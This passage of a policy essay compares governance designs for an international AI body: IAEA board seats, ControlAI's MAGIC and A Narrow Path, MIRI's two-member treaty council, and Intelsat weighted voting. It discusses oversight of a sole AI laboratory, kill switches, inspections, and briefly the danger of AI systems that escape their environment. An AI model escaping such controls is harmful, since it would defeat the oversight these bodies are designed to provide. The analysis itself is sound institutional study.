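| 1957 | 23 | 60 | 38% |
| 1963 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 1973 | 34 | 103 | 33% |
| 2025 | 35 | 181 | 19% |

From 1977 onward, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian states pressed for more elected seats on the board. The United States and Britain doubted that a larger board would work well. A later American paper warned that a board of 44 would find it harder to reach consensus and might turn from an executive body into a legislature. The debate moved between the board and the General Conference for 22 years.

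### The 1999 amendment is still not in force

On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved a board of 43 members. IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999) provides for 18 designated seats and 25 elected ones. It fixes the number of designated seats in each area. Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, and the Far East would each gain one designated seat. The amendment would also end the ranking of the world's ten leading states.

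As of autumn 2026, the amendment had not taken effect. IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) reported that 68 of the required 120 states had accepted it by June 2025. Niger and Senegal have since accepted it, bringing the total to 70, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's list in *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*. The IAEA now has 181 members, which raises the requirement to 121. Britain, France, Germany and Japan have accepted the amendment, but the United States, Russia, China and India have not.

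The number of acceptances required also rises by two for every three states that join the agency. It went from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, an increase of about four every three years. Only eight states accepted the amendment between 2017 and 2025, or one a year, so at these rates it would never come into force.

In addition to 121 acceptances, the amendment requires a list that places every member state in one of the eight areas, and 90% of those voting in both the board and the General Conference must approve the list. If all 35 board members voted, four could block it. Any later change to the list would need consensus within every area it affected and another 90% vote in both bodies.

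The list is difficult mainly because of Israel. Arab states said in 1998 that they would accept any enlargement that did not put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace. The high threshold gave them that protection, but it also left other countries without an area, and a state without an area cannot win an elected seat. Kazakhstan listed 17 such states in 2023. It had been trying to join an area for three decades. Just before the 2025 General Conference, it announced that it would run against the Philippines for the Far East seat, and after hurried negotiations the Far East group agreed to admit it and Kyrgyzstan. Twelve states still have no area. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft list existed, some replied that the subject was too sensitive, and others said there were several drafts.

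### What happens when technical rank changes

Article VI in principle lets the board's membership adapt quickly. The board designates the leading states every year, and the article does not name them. If one country overtook another in nuclear technology, the board could designate it in the other's place within a year, without an amendment.

In practice, hardly any states have lost a designated seat. Ten members of the first board, in 1957, held seats for technical advancement: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, Brazil, India, Japan, Australia and South Africa. All ten had designated seats in 2025–26, with Russia in the Soviet Union's place. Germany, China and the Netherlands held the other three. Germany and China gained theirs when amendments created more designated seats, so the board did not have to take a seat from another state to make room.

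South Korea has more than two dozen power reactors, but China and Japan hold the Far East's two designated seats, and South Korea was not on the board in 2025–26. The 1999 amendment, which has not yet taken effect, would give the area a third designated seat. South Korea was the second state to accept it, in February 2000.

One reason for the inertia is that the sitting members, who include the states with the most to lose, judge which states are most advanced. Another is that Article VI provides no measure of how advanced a state is. In 1988 a working group tried six ways of dividing seats, including by nuclear power development, research capability, population and financial contribution, and concluded that relying on any single one was futile. In the 1990s a group of experts made some progress on a list of criteria but could not agree on how much weight to give each.

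Spain had proposed a more mechanical rule in 1982. Designated seats would have gone to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, and the number of seats would have grown with the agency's membership. Seats could then have changed hands without an amendment or a debate about which states had fallen in rank. Developing countries largely ignored the proposal because they wanted more elected seats, and the Soviet Union thought a later version too radical.

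A compute authority would face the same choice under more time pressure, because a country's position in AI can change much faster than its stock of reactors. A rule like Spain's would be easier to apply to chips, which inspectors can count, than to a vague idea of technical advancement. But in a treaty meant to restrain AI, it would reward states for building up the computing power the authority was supposed to limit. Leaving the ranking to the board avoids that incentive, though the IAEA's record suggests that a board will find it much easier to add a newcomer than to tell a founding member it no longer qualifies.

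## What governing bodies did ControlAI's 2024 plan propose?

In October 2024 ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. It proposes an international AI safety commission and a joint research unit called GUARD.

Andrea Miotti and Tolga Bilge, who co-wrote the plan, had drafted similar bodies before. In 2023 Miotti co-wrote a proposal for a single world laboratory, called MAGIC, and worked with Akash Wasil on a treaty to cap training compute. Bilge had drafted a treaty that included a joint laboratory. All these designs share a difficulty, because regulators can learn what the most advanced AI can do only from the one laboratory allowed to build it.

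### National controls first, international bodies second

The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, countries would immediately outlaw AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their environment, and require licenses for models above a certain size. National regulators could stop training runs, revoke licenses and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

*A Narrow Path* proposes the international institutions in Phase 1 to keep these controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or rogue projects. In Phase 2, scientists would develop ways to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people could eventually build very powerful systems and keep control of them.

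Baruch wanted roughly the opposite order in 1946, with international control first. ControlAI's order is faster because a government can restrain its own companies without waiting for a treaty organization. But a country that moved early would have to rely on its own intelligence services to learn whether its rivals were doing the same.

ControlAI's campaign page, *Our Campaign*, repeats the plan's opening lines and reports that 24 British members of parliament and officials support its statement on AI risk. Supporting that statement commits them to much less than backing a commission with power over national laboratories would.

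### MAGIC, a single laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an institution that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal everywhere else. Member states would make cloud companies block such runs and would check one another's enforcement. They would also restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

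MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and try to build equally capable ones it could prove safe. If that worked, it would slowly move on to more capable models. If not, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

ControlAI wanted the laboratory to be at a secure site in a neutral country and suggested Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China. Its computers would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for leaking secrets. ControlAI also considered an alternative, a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. It thought this might speed up progress on safety but would make security and control harder.

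Any country could join, although the United States and China might lead the founding group. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted many states to join the moratorium but few people to work on the most advanced research, so membership would not give a country access to the laboratory. MAGIC would select researchers for their expertise, check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and aim for international representation where possible. It would also vet results before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

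A small country could therefore obey the ban without having any citizens inside the laboratory. In return it would get a share of the benefits, starting with scientific results such as medical advances. It would need some way to object if the laboratory took too much risk or if the benefits never arrived. The proposal refers to "governance structures" that would reconcile wide membership with limited access to the laboratory, but it doesn't describe a governing board, a voting rule or a method of choosing a director.

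The plan also does not explain how MAGIC would share out computing power. In some versions of MAGIC, outside researchers could use its chips remotely through a "compute bank", and MAGIC would monitor what they ran. The bank's staff would decide every week how to allocate computing power, and members would presumably want a say in those decisions.

### The laboratory becomes the regulator

A second paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), proposed a much more powerful MAGIC. It addressed the governments about to attend Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. MAGIC would set and update two compute thresholds. Only MAGIC could train models above the higher threshold, which would start at 10²⁴ FLOP. For a model between the two thresholds, a company would have to convince a regulator that the model kept the risk of human extinction acceptably low. MAGIC would decide what level of risk was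 acceptable and certify the national regulators who applied that standard.

MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", a set of procedures for halting a training run or withdrawing a model in an emergency. Governments would rehearse these procedures every few months. In one suggested drill, officials would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

Companies would have to prove to someone else that their models were safe, but the standard for MAGIC's own models is much vaguer. MAGIC could build powerful AI once "MAGIC researchers and world leaders" had compelling evidence that it could do so safely. Miotti does not identify the leaders or say what happens if the researchers are convinced but half of the leaders are not.

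The same paper criticizes AI companies' voluntary safety policies because each company decides for itself how much risk to take, and no outsider enforces that decision. MAGIC, as described, partly shares this weakness. Unlike the companies, it would answer to governments and would not be racing competitors, but how much these differences help depends on which governments could stop MAGIC and by what vote.

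Miotti hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit. No such treaty existed when ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* eleven months after the summit.

### A treaty with a yearly meeting in Geneva

At about the same time, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating it above 10²¹, a level that sixteen H100s would reach in less than a day. The treaty articles do not mention MAGIC. Instead, members would promise to negotiate in good faith over an international agency to be created later.

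Until then, states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper threshold. The treaty has no voting rule for these meetings and no amendment procedure. If members disagreed, the original threshold would presumably stand, and if most agreed on a lower one, it would probably bind only the states that accepted it.

The future agency would verify compliance, do research on very powerful AI and adjust both thresholds. It could lift the upper threshold if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The agency would thus both produce and judge the evidence, and a favorable judgment would give it a new research program.

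The text also contradicts itself. A separate article requires every member to ban the development of human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute it takes, with no exception for the agency. Under a literal reading, the work would still be illegal in every member state even if the agency lifted the compute limit.

Enforcement would be weak in the early years. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, and they would have to negotiate a separate protocol before independent evaluators could investigate inside their borders. They would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where a veto could block any response. They would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so a court could decide a dispute only if both sides agreed to use one.

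The treaty would enter into force once any two countries ratified it, even if neither had a large data center. The UN Atomic Energy Commission had wanted to wait for every state whose participation was essential. Miotti's rule prevents one reluctant power from delaying the start, but the treaty would accomplish little until the leading AI states joined. A member could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. In that time, it could prepare a large training run to begin on the day its withdrawal took effect.

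### Bilge's ceiling on the laboratory

Miotti credits Bilge's draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, as one of the models for the compute-cap treaty. Scholefield and colleagues report a ceiling of 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP for the draft's joint laboratory. That is 250 times the limit of 10²³ FLOP for everyone else.

Neither of the MAGIC papers sets a numerical limit on how much computation the laboratory itself may perform. A fixed limit would make supervision much simpler, because inspectors would only have to work out how many operations the laboratory's chips had performed and would not have to judge the quality of its safety evidence.

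But the ceiling would need regular revision too. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, which compounds to 243-fold over five years. By then, a company training legally at 10²³ FLOP could match the largest run the laboratory could have made at the start. Someone would have to lower both limits in the meantime, and the people who knew most about algorithmic progress would probably work at the laboratory.

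The three drafts that Miotti wrote or co-wrote divide the work as follows.

| | MAGIC proposal | *Taking control* | Compute-cap treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the thresholds | MAGIC | MAGIC | The yearly conference reviews the upper one; the future agency adjusts both |
| Checking other developers | Member states, which also check one another | National regulators with MAGIC's certification | Each state, then the future agency |
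| Doing the most advanced research | MAGIC | MAGIC | The future agency |
| Deciding that this research may go further | MAGIC | MAGIC's researchers and "world leaders" | The future agency |
| Voting rule for members | None | None | None |

Each draft puts rule-making and research in one organization. Hausenloy and colleagues mention an outside monitoring agency that would make sure developers followed the best safety methods, and think an outside auditor similar to the IAEA could work alongside MAGIC, but they give neither body any power over the laboratory.

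### Can a commission supervise the laboratory it learns from?

There are good reasons to keep the two jobs together. Few people understand the most advanced models, and a single organization would have to recruit them only once. The researchers who discovered a more efficient training method could tell the rule-makers the same day, and they could lower the threshold before the method spread. In an emergency, the people with the authority to act would already know the system.

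But a laboratory that regulates itself has reasons to be lenient with itself. Its budget and its scientists' careers depend on the research continuing, and its member states are waiting for the benefits. It also benefits from strict limits on everyone else. If MAGIC lowered the threshold for companies, a government whose companies lost business could not easily tell whether MAGIC was responding to a real danger or protecting its monopoly.

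ControlAI's later plan has a commission as well as a research unit, GUARD. This is an improvement if it means that the people who want a training run are no longer the ones who approve it. But the commission would still depend on GUARD for information. If GUARD asked to train a model with ten times as much compute as its last one, and submitted test results showing low risk, a commission staffed only by diplomats and lawyers could ask for more tests, but GUARD would run those too. If GUARD had a monopoly like MAGIC's, no outside laboratory could legally train a comparable model to check the results. And if it had secrecy rules like MAGIC's, a scientist could go to prison for describing a problem to an outsider.

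To supervise GUARD properly, the commission would need its own evaluators, with direct access to the models and enough computing power to repeat the tests. GUARD's staff would need a legal right to speak to these evaluators. The commission would also need to be able to cut off GUARD's chips, since otherwise GUARD could ignore a refusal. The commission would therefore be much larger and more technical than a committee of government delegates, though it would not need to build advanced AI itself.

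The IAEA depends less on the operators it inspects than an AI commission would, because its inspectors can measure nuclear material and compare the result with what a state has declared. An AI commission would have to judge whether a new kind of system was safe, and Miotti concedes that experts do not yet know how to demonstrate safety. Its members would often vote on evidence that reasonable specialists interpret differently, so the share of votes needed for approval would matter a great deal.

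A second laboratory would help because the commission would hear more than one expert opinion. In the network that Hausenloy and colleagues considered, scientists at one site could test another site's models. The main drawback is that more people would know how to build dangerous systems. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) suggests separating the functions further, with a political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency, a laboratory and a way to settle disputes. The scientific commission could then advise the council independently of the laboratory, if its members had access to the laboratory's work.

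### Objections to the plan and its predecessors

Some critics reject any exemption from a compute cap for a joint laboratory. The case for the cap is that nobody knows how to build human-level AI safely. Critics argue that this is as true of an international organization as of OpenAI or an army, and that a system that escaped control would be just as dangerous whoever had built it. The MAGIC proposal's partial answer is that a laboratory without rivals can stop without falling behind. This is an advantage, since competition is a large part of why companies hurry. But it only reduces the danger if someone in the organization is willing and able to order the stop, and the MAGIC papers don't specify which person or body that would be.

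A reader commenting on *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD could win over industry by selling shares and charging for access to its models, as AI companies do now. GUARD would then need less money from governments, but its investors would want a return and its customers would want the newest model. The commission would therefore be regulating an organization with many of the commercial motives that the plan is meant to remove. Funding from member states would avoid this, although a large contributor could threaten to withhold its money.

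The same reader questioned who should control the emergency shutdown. Under the plan, officials could call on the developer or the company supplying the computing power to turn a model off, but either company might hesitate because shutting down a popular model is expensive. The reader proposed giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if it was used needlessly, then decided that the plan's controls built into the chips were probably meant to give the regulator this power. The concern is stronger for GUARD if it owned its chips, because it would then be both developer and supplier, and nobody outside the organization that caused the emergency would receive the shutdown order.

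A critic also thought the plan's ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems was too broad. One of the plan's authors replied that it applied only to "found systems", meaning systems that developers obtain through mathematical optimization, and not to code that people write. The critic answered that this still includes almost every useful AI system, such as ChatGPT, because developers train them through optimization. The critic seems to be right about the definition. The ban would restrict what these systems may do without prohibiting the systems themselves, but regulators would still have to watch a very large number of them.

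The plan has also drawn criticism for relying on national regulators that are independent of politicians. China's one-party system gives regulators little such independence, and local officials often protect companies that bring growth and prestige. During the country's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local officials under-reported industrial emissions until the central government sent its own inspectors. The IAEA inspects civil nuclear sites in China alongside agencies that belong to party-led ministries, which shows that an international body can verify facts without a politically independent partner. An AI commission that relied on its own inspectors might be more practical because it could ask less of national regulators, but China and the United States would both have to let those inspectors in.

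China could also have less reason to stay in the agreement as it learned to make more of its own advanced chips, because the threat of losing foreign supplies would matter less. One suggested remedy is to offer China senior posts at GUARD and exclusive use of the models that pass GUARD's safety tests. Other large states would probably ask for the same, and GUARD's leaders would then owe their jobs partly to the governments whose compliance the commission had to judge.

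## Could the United States and China govern a treaty by mutual consent?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a treaty by Scher and colleagues in November 2025. Unlike Miotti's drafts, it has a voting rule, which requires both the United States and China to agree.

MIRI's earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed a fifteen-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. The council would decide most questions by simple majority, and every member state would also vote in a plenary. The notes mentioned a treaty between only two leading powers as an alternative, which MIRI had adopted as its proposal by November. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" American and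 Chinese.

### What Article III provides

Article III calls the governing board the Executive Council and the secretariat the Coalition Technical Body. The council appoints a director-general to run the technical body for a four-year term and can recall that person early.

Each member can block decisions in two ways. The council's own "proactive" decisions need a consensus of both members, and either member can veto decisions of the technical body, which otherwise stand. It therefore matters a great deal which body handles a question. The council can delegate some of its authority to the technical body, and decisions that had needed both members' approval would then stand unless one of them objected.

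The veto covers the technical body's decisions to pause training and shut down chips, as well as its training thresholds. The body can order a pause if monitors see worrying behavior in a model during training, and an operator must switch off any group of chips whose activity the body cannot verify. The draft makes no exception for a council member whose own companies are involved. Read literally, it would let the United States veto an order to pause an American training run.

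In the earlier draft, every member state contributed to the regular budget, on a scale derived from the UN's. Having only council members pay makes it cheaper for other countries to join, but it also means the inspectors depend on two funders, either of which could delay the next budget.

Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the council, though Article III has no procedure for admitting them. Changing the governance structure requires an amendment, which needs consensus, so either founder could keep out any candidate. A third member would gain a veto but would still rank below the founders, because the draft gives the United States and China, rather than the whole council, access to everything the technical body learns and has their inspectors approve training runs.

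### Two signatures for every monitored run

Under the draft, the government concerned would report any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and supply the code, the training data and an estimate of the total computation. The technical body could refuse permission if its staff did not get enough access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing before it started.

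Either inspector could refuse or demand changes. The draft does not limit the reasons for refusing, set a deadline or offer an appeal. The rule applies in every member state, so a Brazilian laboratory would need American and Chinese signatures, but Brazil would have no say over runs in either country.

Under the earlier draft, 30 days of silence from the agency counted as approval, although the agency could give itself more time. Silence now counts as refusal, so an overworked inspector could hold up a laboratory as effectively as a hostile one.

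A run needs the signatures only to start, and the draft has no provision for withdrawing one. If China approved an American run and regretted it a week later, it would have to persuade the technical body to order a pause, and the United States could apparently veto that order. An inspector with doubts would therefore have good reason not to sign in the first place.

### An emergency change and its thirty days

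Suppose that on 1 March the director-general learns of a new training method that makes a run of 10²³ FLOP as dangerous as one of 10²⁴ used to be. The director-general immediately uses the emergency power to lower the upper threshold to 10²³ for thirty days. If both council members approve the change, it stays in force. If China approves and the United States does not, the threshold goes back to 10²⁴ on 31 March.

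The text is unclear on whether the United States could veto the change on 2 March. One paragraph of Article III gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, with no time limit and no exception for emergencies. Another provides that emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days" and mentions the veto only in relation to what happens afterwards. A lawyer could argue that the specific rule overrides the general one, which would protect the change from a veto for the full thirty days.

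Other wording weakly suggests that a council member could veto an emergency change before it expires. In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues write that the technical body's rapid decisions must survive a veto by any council member. MIRI's *Summary* describes emergency changes that last "up to thirty days", which leaves room for an earlier end. If an early veto is possible, an emergency change would last only until a government on the council objected. The drafters could add one sentence to make clear whether early vetoes are allowed. They could also specify whether the director may issue the same change again on day 31, and whether the power can raise a threshold as well as lower it.

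Even after the change lapsed, China could keep most of its effect by having Chinese inspectors refuse to sign for any run between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, in any member state. In that range, the more cautious of the two countries can block a run whatever the official threshold is.

This would not work for the lower threshold. If the director cut it from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP and the United States let the change lapse, runs between the two figures would again need no signature, and the more permissive country would prevail. The emergency power also covers the size at which chip clusters need monitoring and which research is restricted, and the inspectors' signatures would help little with either. So the thirty-day rule matters most for small runs, small clusters and research, which are also the hardest activities to detect.

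In the earlier draft, the council would try for 24 hours to reach consensus on the same case, then decide by majority vote. If all fifteen members took part, eight could keep the lower threshold in force even if the United States and China both wanted to restore the old one.

### Could a member block an inspection of itself?

A council member could block a challenge inspection on its own territory. If China had evidence of an undeclared data center in Nevada and asked for an inspection, Article X would require the council's consensus, and under Article III a proposal without consensus fails. The United States is half of the council, and neither article requires it to recuse itself, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention would.

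If the United States let the request through, it could still obstruct the inspection by rejecting the inspectors, whom both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must approve. The technical body is supposed to maintain lists of approved people, which should reduce disputes, but Article X does not specify what happens if the two countries cannot agree on a team.

If the United States and China agreed to inspect a site in France, France would have no vote and would have to open the site within 24 hours. Under *Article X* of the earlier draft, a majority of the fifteen-member council could have ordered an inspection anywhere, including in the United States or China, though the inspected state would have had to approve the inspection team.

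The same gap exists after an inspection, because a member could block a finding that it had broken the treaty. A member could also block the council from finding that one of its military strikes, such as a US bombing of a data center abroad, had been unnecessary or disproportionate.

The two countries would have other ways to watch each other. Monitoring of declared chip clusters would be continuous and require no council vote. Each country would also gather its own intelligence, and the draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. But challenge inspections are for sites that these methods miss. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, worried that both governments might divert some chips before monitoring began and put top scientists to work on secret projects.

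A refusal would at least be visible, and China could retaliate. Its inspectors could stop approving American training runs until the United States let someone into the Nevada site. This would give China leverage, because it would block every American laboratory that wanted to train a medium-sized model. But it would hurt the laboratories that had declared their work, while the suspected project carried on.

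### What a larger council would cost

Consensus gets harder as a council grows. If each member approves a typical proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* members approve is 0.9ⁿ.

| Council members | All approve, if members decide independently | If refusals overlap as little as possible | If refusals always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 80% | 90% |
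| 5 | 59% | 50% | 90% |
| 15 | 21% | 0% | 90% |

A fifteen-member council that required unanimity would match the two-member council's 81% success rate only if each member approved 98.6% of proposals. The voting rule matters as much as the size. If ten votes out of fifteen were enough, members who each approved 90% of proposals would pass 99.8% of them. The fifteen-seat council in MIRI's earlier draft could therefore have acted easily under its original majority rule, but would probably have been deadlocked under the consensus rule that replaced that rule.

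This model leaves out a lot. The last two columns show that its assumption that members object independently matters a lot for a large council but hardly matters for two members. Allies tend to object to the same things, which helps a large council because several refusals then block only one proposal. If the members object to different things, a council of fifteen might never agree on anything.

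The model also gives every member the same chance of approving a proposal. Suppose instead that the United States and China each approve 60% of proposals, and thirteen other states each approve 99%. The United States and China would both approve 36% of proposals, and all fifteen states would approve 32%. Adding the thirteen states would lower the approval rate by only four percentage points, because nearly all the difficulty would be in getting both the United States and China to approve.

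Diplomats also rewrite proposals until nobody objects, as the IAEA board usually does, which raises the success rate but may weaken the result. A veto can lower the success rate, because a government that knows its vote is essential may hold out for a concession on tariffs or another issue unrelated to AI. The figure of 0.9 is an assumption that makes the arithmetic easy, and nobody has the data to estimate the real one.

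### The case for two members

Scher and colleagues argue that the rule reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. No other country's consent would add as much time. They also argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties must approve each change, which the arithmetic above supports.

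The American and Soviet missile treaties are precedents for leaving a treaty to two rivals. They had no international agency, and each side checked the other's compliance. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the proposal to a defensive alliance between former enemies who face an urgent common threat. MIRI argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could be effective even if some countries refuse to join.

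This is a good argument for requiring both countries to sign, since the 1946 plan failed largely because the Soviet Union would not. The argument for requiring both to approve every later decision is weaker. The United States and China have each joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives neither a veto over any decision, including inspections. They might insist on more protection for AI, which matters more to their economies and armed forces than chemical weapons do. But they could keep a mutual veto over amendments and still let someone else decide whether to inspect a suspicious building.

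### Deadlock and exclusion

The two-member rule makes the treaty depend on relations between the United States and China. A crisis over Taiwan or trade could stop the council from approving an inspection, a budget and a new director in the same month. The ban on large training runs would stay in force because it needs no renewal, but the means of checking compliance would not last as long, since inspectors need to be paid and the director's term runs out. If the deadlock continued, each country would gradually lose confidence that the other was obeying the ban.

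States excluded from the council have a different complaint, which is that they can recommend amendments but not vote on them. Under MIRI's rule, an amendment takes effect for everyone as soon as the council's members agree, so Japan could be bound by new obligations that only two foreign governments had approved. IAEA amendments also bind the states that opposed them, but only after two thirds of all members accept them.

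A country could leave the treaty, but it would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under the council's supervision. After it left, other states could still attack its facilities if they had credible evidence of a superintelligence project. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be difficult because one country's exit could restart the race. That makes sense for a ban, but it also makes joining riskier for a country that cannot influence later changes to the treaty.

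Scher and colleagues think most states would join anyway, out of concern about superintelligence, for access to chips or under pressure from sanctions. This seems plausible for countries that import all their AI hardware. It is less certain for the Netherlands, where ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. A country in that position could demand a council seat in exchange for cooperating. Scher and colleagues anticipate adding states with "specific leverage over AI development", but each such bargain would add another veto.

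Other designs instead accept a greater risk that China will not join. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint AI project that would be less exposed to a Security Council stalemate than a UN-led one, but also less likely to include China. MIRI could not accept that risk, because it estimates that a halt without China would fail within months.

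### Recalling the director-general

The power to recall a director-general can threaten that person's independence, as the case of José Bustani shows. Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the OPCW, the chemical weapons agency. Its members reappointed him unanimously in 2000 for a term lasting until 2005. Early in 2002 the United States, the agency's largest funder, demanded that he leave, accusing him of mismanaging money and acting without consulting member states. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was building a case for war.

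In March 2002 the United States put a motion of no confidence in José Bustani, director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to the organization's 41-member council. The motion needed 28 votes in favor and got 17, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then took the matter to a special session of the plenary, where abstentions do not count. On 22 April the plenary dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states that took part voted to remove him.

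The convention does not mention dismissing a director-general. In 2003 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment cases from many international bodies, ruled that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation. By then his successor had been in the job for about a year.

Under MIRI's draft, a single country would find it harder to remove a director. Recall is presumably one of the proactive decisions that need consensus, so the United States would have needed the agreement of China, which voted to keep Bustani. A country that lost in the council would also have no plenary to turn to. The earlier draft required two thirds of the council, or ten votes if all fifteen members took part, so a large coalition could have removed a director over China's objection.

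But either country could still end a director's tenure after four years by refusing reappointment, which also needs consensus. Until then, it could veto the director's decisions and block the budget. A director who wanted a second term would have to avoid offending either government, and might hesitate to lower a threshold in an emergency if one of them was known to oppose it.

Article III lets the United States and China dismiss the director whenever they both agree to, without giving a reason, holding a hearing or allowing an appeal. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA Statute, it also does not forbid the director to take instructions from governments. A director who found that both countries were hiding chips would be reporting to the only two states that could dismiss the director. A single seven-year term and a short list of grounds for dismissal would offer more protection,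 though the two countries would then have to keep a bad director for longer.

### Where talks between the two governments stand

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to accept such a treaty, and suggested working toward one in stages. The two leaders would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Officials would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs. The two governments would negotiate limits only after that.

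By December 2026 the two governments had taken a few of the early steps. After a September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

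The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) noted that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. The incident channel resembles part of MIRI's second stage, but the first stage's joint declaration does not yet exist. Neither government has announced negotiations over a limit on training or a shared council.

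US chip policy is moving away from what MIRI's draft treaty would require. The treaty's technical body would normally approve chip sales between member states, including sales from the United States to China. Since 19 November, however, companies have needed a US license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

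## What happens if votes are weighted by investment or computing power?

MIRI's draft would attract the two strongest AI states by giving each a veto. Weighted voting is another way to attract strong states, because members that contribute more money or chips get more votes. The closest precedent is Intelsat, a consortium that governments set up in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought, a research group, has adapted Intelsat's rules for a joint project to develop AGI.

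### Intelsat's first rules gave the United States a majority

Intelsat's founders expected the satellites to cost $200 million. Each paid a fixed percentage of the bill, owned the same percentage of the system and cast the same percentage of the votes on its governing committee. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each, according to Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The Vatican, the smallest of the 19 founders, had 0.05%. A member needed 1.5% for its own seat on the committee, but smaller members could combine their shares to get a joint seat.

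The committee tried to agree unanimously. If it failed, ordinary questions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could decide them alone. Fourteen listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. At the start that meant 73.5 votes, because the United States held 61. The other members had 39 between them, so they could not pass a listed matter without the United States, and it needed 12.5 of their votes. France and West Germany together had slightly fewer than that, but Britain and either one had enough.

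If all 15 European members opposed an American budget, the United States could turn only to Canada, Australia and Japan. Together they had 8.5 votes, fewer than the 12.5 extra votes required, so the budget would fail. But after 60 days of deadlock over a budget, contract or launch for the first satellites, the requirement dropped to 8.5 extra votes. The United States had less reason to compromise because it could wait two months and then outvote the European members with those three allies.

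Each new member slightly reduced everyone else's share, but the newcomers' initial shares could total no more than 17%. Admitting them therefore could not reduce the American share below 50.6%, which was still a majority. The American member was a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). It had the largest vote on the committee and also managed the satellites as a contractor under the committee's supervision.

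### The permanent agreement took away the American veto

The 1964 arrangement was temporary, and the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) replaced it in 1973. Under the new agreement, a member's investment share matched its share of all use of the satellites. Intelsat recalculated these shares every March from the previous six months of use, and members paid one another for the changes. Only the part of a member's share that came from international traffic and a few similar domestic links counted toward its votes.

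No governor on the new board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally. If the board could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four governors with two thirds of the votes supported it
- all the governors except three supported it, however few votes they had

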